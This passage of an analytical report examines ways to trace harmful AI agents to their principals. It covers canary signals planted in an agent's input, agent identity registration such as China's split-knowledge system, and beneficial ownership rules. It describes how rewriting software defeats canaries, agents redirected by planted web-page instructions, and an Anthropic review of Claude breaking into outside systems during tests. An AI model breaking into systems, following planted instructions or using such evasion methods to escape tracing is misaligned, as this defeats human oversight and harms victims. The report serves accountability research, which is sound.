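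Hugging Face knew it was dealing with an AI agent and looked for the source. The police did not suspect an AI, because a false tip from an AI model looks much like one from a person. Even a perfect tracing system would not have helped them, since they had no reason to use it.

### Searching logs without a clue

A vendor can have a complete record of a harmful session and still fail to find it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August it found that the scan had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January.

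Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. But Anthropic was looking for break-ins, which leave fairly distinctive traces, while the emails in the invented chain could look like any other friendly correspondence.

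A victim can narrow the search by telling the vendor when the agent acted, but thousands of other sessions may have been active at the same time, so the vendor also needs something more specific to search for. In the Hugging Face case, the stolen credentials happened to serve this purpose, because the same unusual strings turned up in both companies' investigations. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a link deliberately.

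They accept that investigators can already trace individual agents by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. But they worry that each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can handle them.

### The canary protocol

A canary, in this protocol, is a signal that somebody places in text the agent will read, so that it also appears in the vendor's record of what the model received. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places the canaries and asks vendors to search for them. Suppose the victim in the invented chain goes to the police while the agent is still writing. The protocol would then have four steps:

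1. The police list some signals that would seem natural in the victim's emails. They secretly choose k of them at random and work them into the victim's next replies.
2. They note when the agent read the replies, and send every participating vendor the chosen signals, a short period around that time and a threshold, m.
3. Each vendor checks every session that was active in that period and counts how many of the k signals appear in the text its model received.
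4. The vendor ranks the sessions that contain at least m of the signals. It can investigate these itself or give the results to the police.

The threshold can be lower than k because some signals may be lost, for example if the agent's software summarises the emails or the vendor's detector misses a signal.

The vendor searches its own systems, so the police do not see unrelated conversations. Ordinary users do not have to register their agents beforehand or identify themselves. The vendor must keep the request secret from the account holder, who could otherwise shut the agent down or change what it reads.

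Placing the signals is easy when the agent answers messages. If it only contacts others, the authority has to guess where it will go next. An agent working through a company's servers one by one will probably reach the next server soon, so the authority could leave a marked file there and set an alert for when something opens it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the file and the search finds nothing, but no one else comes under suspicion.

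The signals have to go into the model because its answers do not identify the account. Model fingerprinting and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in a model's output) can at best show which model wrote a message. Many accounts use the same model, and only the vendor's records can tell them apart.

### Exact strings and general properties

Chocron and colleagues use two kinds of canary. A lexical canary is a distinctive sequence of characters, such as an invented reference number, which the vendor finds by searching for an exact match. A long enough passage of ordinary text could also serve, if no other session in the period contains it. The victim's earlier emails might therefore work as canaries without any preparation, provided the vendor still has its records.

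A lexical canary is easy to search for, and a random one is very unlikely to appear in another session by chance. But the match fails if the string changes before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may transcribe a reference number incorrectly, and a browsing agent may discard the part of a page that contains it. In tests with an agent that attacked websites, filenames and identifiers in the visible text got through the agent's input filters more often than identifiers in a page's hidden fields. A principal who expects canaries can have software rewrite everything the agent reads, which would remove most exact strings.

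A semantic canary is a property of the text's meaning, style, behaviour, function or structure. In an email it might be an anxious tone or a habit of apologising before each request. The vendor needs a trained classifier to detect it, but the canary can survive paraphrasing or translation.

Many people write anxious emails, so one such property can't identify anyone, and the protocol relies on a combination of properties instead. In the conversation tests, the authority chose five properties from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 different sets. Even a principal who knows the whole list would not know which set the authority chose.

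The properties on the list should be common enough not to look planted, and about equally common, so that a principal cannot concentrate on a few rare ones. To check this, Chocron and colleagues had Claude look for each candidate property in 500 ordinary texts, and dropped the rarest and the most frequent. They also chose properties that the agent needs for its task. A fraudster's agent has to notice a victim's anxiety to exploit it, so software that hides the anxiety also makes the fraud harder.

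### Tests in three settings

For the conversation tests, Chocron and colleagues had a small open-weight model write 200,000 twelve-turn conversations about everyday requests for help. They measured false matches on about 180,000 of these, which had no planted signals. For the web tests, they planted signals in 10,000 real web pages and used about 200,000 unmarked pages for comparison. For the agent tests, they had an AI agent try to break into 15 websites built for practice and find a hidden code on each. They had only 150 unmarked agent sessions for comparison.

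At k = 5, the semantic canaries gave these results when nobody tried to evade them:

| Setting | Threshold (m) | Marked sessions or pages found | Unmarked ones wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Attacks on practice websites | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but means fewer of the marked sessions are found. Requiring all five signals on web pages, for example, cut false matches from 10.6 to 2.0 percent but reduced the share of marked pages found to 86.3 percent.

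The conversation results are the most relevant to the invented chain, but the test conversations were short, artificial and not about fraud. In the web and attack tests, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more to work with and may explain some of its success. The false match rate for attacks is also very uncertain because there were only 150 comparison sessions.

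### What rewriting does

Chocron and colleagues also tested whether software that rewrites the agent's input could defeat semantic canaries. General paraphrasing made little difference to the web and attack results, but it reduced the share found in conversations to just over 80%.

Rewriting aimed at the properties on the list worked better. The vendor still found more than 90% of the marked web pages, probably because a page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. It found about 70% of the attack sessions, but only about 20% of the conversations. The protocol is therefore weakest against a careful principal in conversations, the setting that most resembles email fraud.

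Evasion has drawbacks. In a related test with nine signals, targeted rewriting doubled the length of messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. The attacking agent also solved fewer of its challenges when software rewrote what it read. But these tests used different settings from the table above, so they do not show how much a fraudster would have to give up to achieve the steep fall in conversations, and losing a few numbers may not matter to someone running a romance scam.

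A higher threshold m also makes evasion easier, because the principal can prevent a match by removing fewer of the k chosen signals (at least k − m + 1). Suppose the rewriting software reliably removes 15 of the 30 properties, the principal doesn't know which ones the police drew, and the classifier finds the remaining 15. This prevents a match half the time with k = 5 and m = 3, and about 79 percent of the time with k = 9 and m = 6.

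Instead of rewriting, the principal could make the agent ignore every conversation that might contain a match. This would hardly work for a fraudster who needs many victims, because the listed properties are so common that, with k = 9 and m = 6, the agent would have to abandon 84 percent of unmarked conversations.

### One session among 100,000

Even a false match rate of 1.5 percent can produce many wrong matches, because the vendor applies it to everyone who was using the model at the time. Suppose 100,000 sessions were active in the period the police specify, and one belongs to the agent they are tracing. With k = 5 and m = 3, the search has a 96.4 percent chance of finding the right session, but it also returns about 1,500 wrong ones. With k = 9 and m = 6, the false match rate falls to 0.2 percent, so the search returns only about 200 wrong sessions, but the chance of finding the right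 one falls to 79.0 percent.

Neither result would justify an accusation. Ranking the sessions helps, because one with all the signals comes above one that barely reaches the threshold. An investigator may still have to read hundreds of innocent people's conversations. If the police do not know which vendor the agent uses, they have to ask several, and each vendor adds more false matches.

The police could reduce the number of false matches by running a second test with a new secret set of signals and keeping only the sessions that match both times. If the tests are independent, the probabilities multiply. For k = 9 and m = 6, the chance of finding the agent both times is 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62 percent. The expected number of false matches is 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.002, or 0.4.

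| Procedure | Chance of finding the agent | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| k = 5, m = 3, once | 96.4% | 1,500 |
| k = 9, m = 6, once | 79.0% | 200 |
| k = 9, m = 6, twice | 62% | 0.4 |
| k = 5, m = 3, three times | 90% | 0.3 |

On these assumptions, three rounds of the looser test would be better than two rounds of the strict one. But the figures for repeated tests are calculated from the results of single searches, and they depend heavily on the searches being independent of one another.

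### Why two tests may not be independent

Some people's conversations naturally contain many of the listed properties. An anxious, chatty and apologetic customer may match the first set of signals by chance, and is then more likely than others to match the second. Suppose all 200 false matches come from 1,000 such conversations, each with a one in five chance of matching any given set. A second test would leave about 40 of them, a hundred times as many as the simple multiplication gives.

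Chocron and colleagues chose properties that are about equally common, but they recognise that this does not determine how often the properties occur together. They therefore make no general claim about false matches and measure them in each setting.

A session missed in one test may also be missed in the next. If the agent's software shortens every email before the model reads it, signals lost in the first test will probably be lost in the second. The chance of finding the agent in both tests would then be higher than 62 percent, because sessions that pass the first test would tend to pass the second. But further tests would do little to help find an agent that the first one missed.

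As a better second test, the vendor could compare the emails the victim received from the agent with the model's logged output for each candidate session. An innocent customer may share the victim's anxious tone but has no reason to have received the same replies. This check would probably rule out most of the false matches, unless the principal also rewrites outgoing messages.

The two tests also have to follow the same conversation. An agent may start a new session between them, but looking for accounts that match both tests across different sessions would be unfair to large accounts. With a false match rate of 0.2 percent, an account with 1,000 sessions in the period has about an 86 percent chance of at least one false match. A busy reseller would therefore often match both tests even if none of its customers had done anything wrong.

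### Agents and records out of reach

The protocol does not work on a model that the ministry runs on its own computers. Even if the police placed their signals perfectly, they could still fail, and they might never learn whether the cause was the rewriting, the choice of vendors or the absence of any vendor.

Even when there is a vendor, tracing depends on its cooperation. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor searches honestly and keeps the link between each session and its account. A small hosting company may never have joined the scheme, and one in the ministry's own country might refuse the request or warn the ministry.

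Vendors also delete records after a time, and under a zero-retention agreement they may have none. Finding semantic canaries requires either the text of the sessions or a stored copy of the model's internal signals, which the vendor would keep only briefly. A planned test can work within these limits because the police know in advance when they will need the records, but the agent must still be active. Once the fraudster has the money and stops writing, the police can only search for old emails, and a victim may take months to realise what happened.

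### A correct match with the wrong person

A search can find the exact text in an innocent person's session. If the victim asks an AI assistant for help with a reply, the police's invented reference number will appear in the victim's account. It could also appear in the account of a colleague who receives the email and has an assistant summarise it.

The account may also belong to another victim. An attacker may have stolen its access key, as in the attacks Anthropic linked to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, or redirected an honest company's agent by planting instructions on a web page. In the second case, the vendor has found the right agent and account holder, but the instructions that caused the harm came from an outsider.

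Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised bodies, keep records of them and review each match before acting. They also want the evidence required to depend on the consequences of an error. A vendor might reasonably pause a session on weaker evidence than the police would need to search somebody's home. These safeguards reduce the risk from false matches, but when a match is genuine, a reviewer may find it harder to recognise that the account holder was not involved.

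Relays create a more common version of this problem. They usually pass a customer's text on to the model, so the canaries can reach the vendor, but the account the vendor finds belongs to the relay or to a strawman. In the invented chain, a successful search would let the vendor stop the agent's session but would lead the police only to the reseller.

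## Registering who an agent acts for before it acts

If AI agents carried proof of who they act for, police would not have to search vendors' logs after a fraud. Whoever runs the agent would supply this proof, so it would not depend on the account that calls the model. Registration could therefore work where tracing fails, for example when an agent uses an open-weight model on its owner's computer or calls a model through a reseller. But a principal who wants to hide can avoid registering or register under somebody else's name.

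### Identity binding and agent IDs

In one example from Chan and colleagues, identity binding would let an agent's internet phone calls carry the verified identity of whoever controls it, making telephone scams easier to pursue. The person named need not take all the blame. If an employee's agent causes damage, the company and the manager who reviewed the agent's work might share responsibility.

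An agent ID identifies the software. At minimum, it is a unique identifier for one instance of an agent, meaning a copy with its own user, memory and tools. It can also carry information such as safety certificates. With an ID, a service can block one harmful instance without blocking everyone who uses the same product. Investigators can use it to link incidents at several companies, or sub-agents to the agent that created them.

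An agent ID need not lead to a person. Chan and colleagues compare it to the tail number on an aircraft. Reporters used the tail number of the CIA's Gulfstream to find the company that owned the jet on paper, but an agent ID with no identity bound to it would not let them find even a nominal owner.

If a name is bound to the agent, somebody has to store it. Attaching the name to the agent's output as hidden data or a watermark is unreliable because others may be able to remove it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it when necessary, much as internet providers share customer information in criminal investigations.

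### Buying a laptop

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose "authenticated delegation" for AI agents. A shop that receives an order could use it to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the user has permitted what the agent is doing. The proposal builds on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The company that confirms the sign-in is called an identity provider.

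Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use the purchase of a laptop to show where such checks matter. With the credentials that South and colleagues propose, the purchase could go like this:

1. The buyer signs in to an identity provider, which issues an ID token, a small signed file with information about the buyer.
2. The buyer registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
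3. The buyer signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out the permission, such as one laptop from certain shops for at most $1,200, by Friday.
4. The agent finds a shop that uses a sales agent. The two agents check each other's credentials, since a fake shop could otherwise take the money.
5. The shop's software verifies the signatures with the provider. It also confirms that the permission covers this purchase and that the buyer has not cancelled it.
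6. The agent pays, and the shop keeps a record of the credentials with the order.

A $1,200 spending limit in the delegation token still works if somebody deceives the agent, because the shop's ordinary software enforces it. If the buyer only told the agent about the limit, hidden instructions on a web page might lead the agent to exceed it. South and colleagues suggest that users could describe their limits in plain language and approve a machine-readable version written by an AI model. They acknowledge that the model may translate the limits wrongly, and that people who get too many approval requests stop reading them.

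If the buyer later denies placing the order, the shop can produce a signed permission. But the ID token is the kind people use for everyday sign-ins, so the provider may know little more than an email address. A court needs a provider that has checked the buyer's legal identity.

Even then, the signature shows who gave the permission, not who told them to give it. In the invented chain, the trading company could sign accurate tokens for everything its agent does. The ministry's orders reach the company's staff before any token exists, so a service checking the tokens would not find the ministry.

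### Sub-agents and cancelled permissions

The buyer's agent might ask another agent to compare prices. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the same sign-in standard, would prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it has. The price-comparison agent could get permission to search shops but not to pay them. Services would have to check every link in the chain back to the buyer, and could refuse chains that were too long.

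The proposal also recommends a time limit on each delegation and calls a reliable way to revoke permissions essential. In South and colleagues' design, the delegation token can include an expiry time and an address where services can check whether the user has withdrawn it. This protects the buyer only if services check. A shop that checks when the agent signs in but not when it pays could accept a permission that the buyer cancelled in between.

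### What the standards covered in 2026

OpenID Connect is built on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one application access to another. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once. Developers who use it unchanged for agents often let the agent reuse the user's own token, so the service cannot tell the agent from the user. Others give the agent a permanent key with far more access than it needs.

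The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has addressed some of these problems. One of its methods replaces the user's token with one that shows an agent is acting for the user, and another lets the user approve a request from a different device. But as of April 2026, no widely used type of token could carry a full delegation chain that a service could verify. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, was still at an early stage.

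China published seven national standards for AI agents in June 2026. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) reports that they cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and use outside tools. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the aim was to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses would adopt agents.

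In July, officials held a ceremony in Beijing to issue the first identity codes. More than 2,000 agents in important industries had received one, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (王 and 夏, 2026), a report by China's state broadcaster. The standards are guidance, so companies do not have to follow them. 王 and 夏 describe the codes as unique and traceable but do not explain how anyone checks the identity of the person or company behind an agent.

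The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, has also opened its own network for agent identifiers to the public, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

### China's split-knowledge system

The system that He and colleagues describe checks who is behind each agent but hides that identity from the services the agent uses. They call this "split-knowledge binding" because two government bodies each hold half of the information.

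A person first passes an identity check, including a live facial scan, with China's Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then sends a confirmation and a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a body under the national economic planning agency. The Center always receives the same number for that person, while other services receive different ones, so they cannot use the numbers to combine their records.

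The person then installs the Center's software on their own computer and registers each agent. The agent has a private cryptographic key that it uses to sign its actions and a matching public key that others use to check the signatures. The Center records the public key and issues a credential that confirms a verified person stands behind the agent. The credential contains neither the person's name nor the reference number.

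When the agent calls a service that requires proof, it generates a new proof from this credential, and the service keeps a record.

| Holder | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and reference number | Which agents the person has |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents linked to it | The person's name |
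| Internet registry that issues agents' addresses | The agent's address and public key | Any link to a person |
| Service the agent calls | Which agent made the call, and when | The person's name and reference number |

To trace an agent, a legal authority starts with the service's record, which identifies the agent. It orders the State Information Center to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the Ministry of Public Security to match that number to a name. Neither body learns both the agent's identity and the name, even during the trace. Someone who stole only one body's database would get either agents or names, but could not link them.

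Cancelling a credential takes effect the next time the agent has to present it. But when sub-agents share their parent's software and keys, a trace cannot show which of them acted.

Registration is voluntary under current law, and services decide whether to require proof. An agent that does harm without using a service that requires proof leaves no record in the system. In the invented chain, the agent needs only a mailbox, and neither the mail provider nor the victim is likely to ask for a credential. Even if the law made registration compulsory, the trading company could register truthfully and a trace would end there, because the system checks organisations against a national database of registered companies. Identifying the company's owner would require a different kind of rule.

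He and his colleagues wrote that the system had been built and would open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. No news outlet appears to have reported a launch, so it is unclear whether it opened on time or at all. It is also unclear how the system relates to the identity codes issued in July.

He and his colleagues promised to publish figures after the launch, including the number of registered agents and of traces, if the government allows it. They said in advance that they would not treat a low number of traces as proof of success, because it could also mean that few people were using the system.

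### A real person who is not the principal

A facial scan makes it harder to register an agent with a forged document or in the name of someone who knows nothing about it. It does little against a strawman who passes the scan himself, and a trace would then correctly identify the strawman. He et al. write that finding the person responsible may take an investigation outside the system. Using a strawman also takes little effort because the system scans each person's face only once, although the strawman has to confirm each new agent.

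People have sold Worldcoin eye scans for under $30, and recruiters find people to pass AI vendors' identity checks, which suggests that strawmen would be easy to find. A $30 strawman who covered 1,000 agents would cost 3 cents per agent. A Chinese strawman might charge more because the Chinese police could easily find them, but the buyer could still spread the price over all the agents.

Tracing an agent to a strawman can still help, because it gives the police someone to question who may have met the recruiter or received a bank transfer. In several of the CIA cases, an insider supplied a link that was missing from public records. But a strawman hired online and paid in cryptocurrency may know nothing useful, and one who registered under threat may be too frightened to talk.

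Registration could even help a fraudster gain a victim's trust. The credential correctly shows that a verified person stands behind the agent, but that person may be a strawman. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem with TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. A registry that checks identities should do better, but people with something to hide would have the same reason to seek its approval.

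### Repeated checks

The simplest way to make strawmen harder to use is to check them more than once. In Lin and colleagues' system, an agent stores its owner's biometric data, such as facial data, and checks whoever tries to activate it. The agent can then give other parties a cryptographic proof that it is running the registered program and that the owner passed the check. They argue that this is better than a password or key, which shows only that somebody has it.

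A strawman could no longer pass one scan, hand over the credentials and disappear. The ministry would have to keep each strawman available, which would cost more and give the strawman more chances to learn something or change their mind. If a tenth of the remaining strawmen dropped out each month, about 53 of an original 100 would be left after six months, and each of the 47 or so who had left could be a witness.

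But the check confirms who activated the agent, not whose instructions it follows. A strawman on a monthly wage could pass the scan every morning and then let the ministry's staff instruct the agent. An agent that runs for weeks may also need few activations. Checking more often would annoy honest users, who want agents partly so they don't have to be present.

A delegation that expires has a similar effect. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose tying each agent to a human through a time-limited authorization, so that the owner cannot later deny responsibility. This would work against an owner who signed and then lied about it, but it would not by itself identify the person behind a strawman, because the strawman really did sign and may renew the authorization for another fee.

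### Limits on agents per person

A limit on the number of agents per person would raise the cost directly. With a limit of ten, covering 1,000 agents would take 100 strawmen and cost $3,000 at the same $30 price. A ministry can easily afford that, though a small-time fraudster might not. Exposure would be a bigger problem for the ministry, because any of the 100 strawmen could talk and many might be able to describe the recruiter.

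He and colleagues do not propose a limit on agents per person, but their system could enforce one without learning anyone's name, because the State Information Center can count the agents linked to each reference number. The reference number also creates a privacy problem, because the Center can use it to combine everything it knows about one person's agents into a profile, and a single order to the Ministry of Public Security would reveal that person's name. The system could instead give each agent a new number, but then the Center could no longer count one person's agents.

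Such a limit would also be easy to evade unless it covered sub-agents, because one registered agent could create hundreds of sub-agents that share its keys and need no registration of their own. Companies would probably need a higher limit, or none, since an honest business may run thousands of agents. The trading company could then register all its agents in its own name and would not need strawmen.

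### Penalties for lending an identity

A penalty for lending an identity would discourage people who understand what they are doing and live where the police can reach them. It would do less to discourage someone desperate for money, and nothing to discourage someone in a country whose authorities will not cooperate. It would also be unjust to punish people whose identity was stolen or who registered under threat, and investigators may struggle to tell them from willing strawmen.

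Heavy penalties could also stop strawmen from talking. Someone who faces prison for lending their identity has good reason to claim that the agent was their own and malfunctioned. Reducing the penalty for strawmen who identify the recruiter would work better for attribution, because the strawman may be the only person in the records who can lead investigators to anyone else.

The registry could also cut off a strawman's other agents. In He and colleagues' system, the State Information Center can block everything linked to one reference number without knowing the person's name. A principal who saves money by using one strawman for 1,000 agents risks losing all of them at once. The CIA took a similar risk when it reused front companies, because one discovery could expose several officers.

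### Reasons to stay anonymous

Most people who want to keep their names off an agent are not committing fraud. Losing anonymity can put personal safety and whistleblowers at risk, and Chan and colleagues warn that it may also lead people to keep unusual ideas to themselves. According to He and colleagues, a small business may not want every platform its agent visits to know who it is, because the platform could use that knowledge against it.

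Registration through private companies has risks. South and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could strengthen the large companies that already handle people's sign-ins, and give them more information about what users do. Credentials that the user stores and presents directly could reduce this risk, because a user could prove a single fact, such as being an adult, without telling the identity provider which service had asked.

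He and colleagues answer the privacy objection by separating registration from disclosure. A shop can confirm that somebody is behind an agent without learning who, and a leak of its records would not reveal any names. This answers the worry about platforms well. It also partly answers the worry about government, because one dishonest official or hacked database would not be enough to identify anyone.

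The system does not protect people from a state that misuses both halves. He et al. say that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both bodies. No technical barrier stops an improper order, and the person identified is not notified. Each body can keep a log of its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to review a whole trace. A power meant for serious crime could also spread to minor offences and civil disputes.

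A cryptographic design could divide the ability to identify someone among several custodians, so that tracing would be mathematically impossible unless enough of them cooperated. As He and colleagues concede, this would resist abuse better than their own system, but they point out that the state would probably appoint the custodians. They chose the two-agency design partly because China's national identity service already worked that way.

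They argue that a system like theirs is appropriate only where courts actually restrain the authorities, but decline to judge whether China's courts do. Two of the paper's four authors work for organizations that run the system, and the lead author's company owns part of the business that operates it. What they admit about its weaknesses is therefore more convincing than what they claim about its benefits, which outsiders cannot test.

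Because the owner's identity is private, someone defrauded by a registered agent cannot find out who owns it and has to persuade the authorities to order a trace. He and colleagues defend this restriction on the grounds that any method that let victims identify owners would also be open to the companies and criminals the system is meant to keep out. That is a strong argument against a public register of names. But police often have little time for small losses, so victims also need an affordable way to ask a court to order a trace.

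A victim in another country would have even more trouble. He and colleagues think that countries with strong legal protections should refuse tracing requests from countries without them, unless the request meets the refusing country's standards. They expect this to split the market for agents between the two groups of countries. If the ministry in the invented chain had registered its agent at home through a strawman, foreign police would have to ask the ministry's own government for the strawman's name.

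## Rules that look through companies to their owners

Even if the trading company in the invented chain registered every agent truthfully, a trace would end at the company's name. Beneficial ownership rules are meant to identify the people who own or control the company. Most of these rules exist to fight money laundering. More recently, the US government and Anthropic have also used ownership tests to decide who may use American chips and AI models.

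### FATF's two tests

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering and assesses how well countries follow them. Its Recommendation 24 requires a country's authorities to be able to find out who really owns companies there. FATF tightened the recommendation in March 2022, and its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons*, published a year later, explains the new version.

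Under FATF's definition, a beneficial owner is always a human being, and a company can have several. A person qualifies by owning a large enough share of the company, directly or through other companies. Each country sets its own threshold, up to 25 percent.

A person who controls the company also qualifies, however few shares they own. A founder might hold a small number of shares that carry many votes each, or have the right to appoint most of the senior managers. A lender might be able to turn its loan into voting shares, though an ordinary bank loan rarely counts as control. Control can also be informal, as when a relative or associate runs the company on that person's instructions.

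The control test is essential for organisations without shares, such as foundations and some non-stock companies in the United States, because no share threshold can apply to them. FATF reports that some company formation firms have marketed these organisations for this reason.

If neither test identifies anyone, the bank or other business doing the check records the company's senior managing official. FATF stresses that this does not make the official a beneficial owner. The fallback could still be misleading if a state secretly controls the company. A ministry is not a human being, so a thorough investigator would have to name the officials who exercise its control. A less thorough one might find no owner and record the most senior manager, who in the invented chain is the nominee director.

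FATF wants information about a company's beneficial owners to come from several sources. The company must know who they are, and a public authority must keep a register or have an equally quick way to find out. Banks and regulators can supplement both. FATF found in its country reviews that combining sources worked better than relying on one. Many company registries file what they receive without checking it, so a bank that knows of a different owner may be the only one to notice an error.

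### Dividing up the shares

Suppose a principal wants to own all of a company in a country with a 25 percent threshold. If the principal gives four nominees 24 percent each and a fifth the remaining 4 percent, nobody on the shareholder list reaches the threshold.

A lower threshold makes it harder to hide an owner by splitting shares among nominees. If t is the threshold as a fraction, the smallest number of shareholders who can all stay below it is the whole-number part of 1/t, plus one. That means five people at 25 percent, six at 20 percent, 11 at 10 percent and 21 at 5 percent. Every extra nominee costs money and could reveal the owner. But a lower threshold also means more paperwork for honest companies with many small investors. Where the law says "more than 25 percent", four nominees with exactly 25 percent each are enough.

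Dividing the shares among five nominees changes nothing in law. Under FATF's definition, a nominee shareholder is never the beneficial owner of shares held for somebody else, so the principal still owns 100 percent. The division hides the principal only while nobody knows that the five are nominees. Its practical advantage is that none of them has to pose as the beneficial owner. A single nominee with all the shares would have to, and might then be asked where the money came from.

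When ownership runs through a chain of companies, two reasonable ways of counting it can give different answers. Suppose someone owns 60 percent of company A, which owns 40 percent of company B. Multiplying the two gives an economic interest in B of 24 percent (0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24). If B pays out $100 in dividends and A passes on its share, this person receives $24. On this calculation alone, they fall just short of being a beneficial owner of B.

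But someone with 60 percent of A can normally decide how A votes, and A votes with all of its 40 percent. British law therefore attributes the whole 40 percent to the majority owner. A European Union regulation that applies from July 2027 generally multiplies the percentages, but its separate rule for chains that mix ownership with control would also cover this owner.

### Making nominees declare themselves

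Nominees are legal in many countries and often have an innocent purpose. FATF gives countries three ways to prevent their misuse, which they can combine:

- **Disclosure.** Nominees must tell the company that they are nominees and who instructs them. That information goes to the register, which publicly marks them as nominees.
- **Licensing.** Only licensed or otherwise regulated people may act as nominees, and they must keep records of whom they act for.
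- **Prohibition.** The country bans nominees and enforces the ban.

A disclosure rule would have required Air America's Chinese shareholders to report that they held their shares for the CIA, though the CIA would presumably have told them not to comply.

FATF recognises that a ban or a disclosure duty is hard to apply to informal nominees, who may have no written contract, so it puts more weight on penalties for false declarations in their case. Prosecutors can also use a false declaration as evidence to charge somebody before they have proved what the company was for.

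A footnote in a draft of the guidance suggested exempting nominees from disclosure and licensing rules if their holdings fell below the ownership threshold. *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022), by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, called this a huge mistake, because an owner could divide the shares among many nominees. The criticism is right, because the exemption would let the five nominees in the example above stay silent without breaking the disclosure rule.

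FATF also distinguishes verifying a person's identity from verifying their status as an owner. An identity check confirms that the person exists and is who they say they are, so a willing strawman can pass it with a genuine passport. A status check confirms that the person really exercises an owner's rights and does not take instructions from an undisclosed third party. This is closer to an investigation, and FATF suggests that the police or regulated professionals might do it in risky cases.

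### Registers in the United States, the EU and Britain

The United States came close to having one of the world's largest ownership registers. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. The reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. The register would have been open to law enforcement but not to the public.

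After a series of court challenges, FinCEN exempted all American companies in March 2025. About 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, roughly one in 1,600 of the companies originally covered. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, explain that it covers every company formed in the United States, whatever its size, structure or ownership. FinCEN will also delete the information it had already collected about Americans.

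The exemption depends on where a company was formed, so a foreign owner can use it too. If the ministry formed its trading company abroad and registered it to do business in an American state, the company would have to report its foreign beneficial owners, but it would not have to report anyone if the ministry formed it in Delaware instead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that ending the requirements would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners "without compromising our national security". Reporting did burden those owners, and a spy service would have lied on the form anyway. But the lie would have been an offence, and it would have given investigators a named person to question. Investigators no longer have that opportunity with American companies.

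Bisanz and colleagues note that banks must still collect ownership details when a company opens an account. The law requires FinCEN to revise that rule to fit the narrower reporting rule. Until it does, an investigator looking for the owner of a Delaware company may learn more from its bank than from any government register.

The European Union has kept its registers but restricted who can see them. A 2018 directive opened them to the general public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision, ruling that it interfered too seriously with the rights to privacy and data protection, and several countries closed their registers to the public soon afterwards. A directive adopted in 2024 restores access for people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put that part into national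 law.

The 2024 directive also covers businesses that want to make sure a planned transaction has no link to money laundering or related crimes. An AI vendor worried about fraud might qualify, but one that only wants to know whether a customer has Chinese owners would have a weaker case.

Britain has the most open of the three systems. Anyone can search its register of "people with significant control" online for free. The register covers anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of its board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. Unlike FATF's definition, British law also allows the register to list a government department, so an honest entry for the trading company could name the ministry itself.

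For years the British companies register accepted almost any information people submitted. In November 2025 it began requiring new directors to verify their identities and gave existing directors a year to comply. Similar requirements apply to people with significant control over a company. This should remove invented people from the register, but it does much less to expose real people who hold shares for somebody else, because the check confirms who they are without establishing whose shares they hold.

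### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

An investigator can use a beneficial ownership register to find out who owns a company, but the consequences of that ownership depend on other laws. American sanctions law imposes consequences based directly on ownership. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, publishes a list of blocked people and organisations. Americans may not do business with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is also blocked if blocked parties together own 50 percent or more of it, even if the company itself is not listed.

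The rule carries the block down a chain of companies. If a blocked person owns 60 percent of company A, then A is blocked too, and anything that A owns counts as the property of a blocked party. OFAC therefore looks at each link separately and does not multiply the percentages:

| What the blocked person owns | Economic interest in the last company | Reaches 25% by multiplication? | Is the last company blocked? |
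|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of A, which owns 40% of B | 24% | No | No, though A is |
| 60% of A, which owns 60% of B | 36% | Yes | Yes |
| 51% of A, which owns 51% of B, which owns 51% of C | 13.3% | No | Yes |
| 49% of A, with a contract to run it | 49% | Yes | No |

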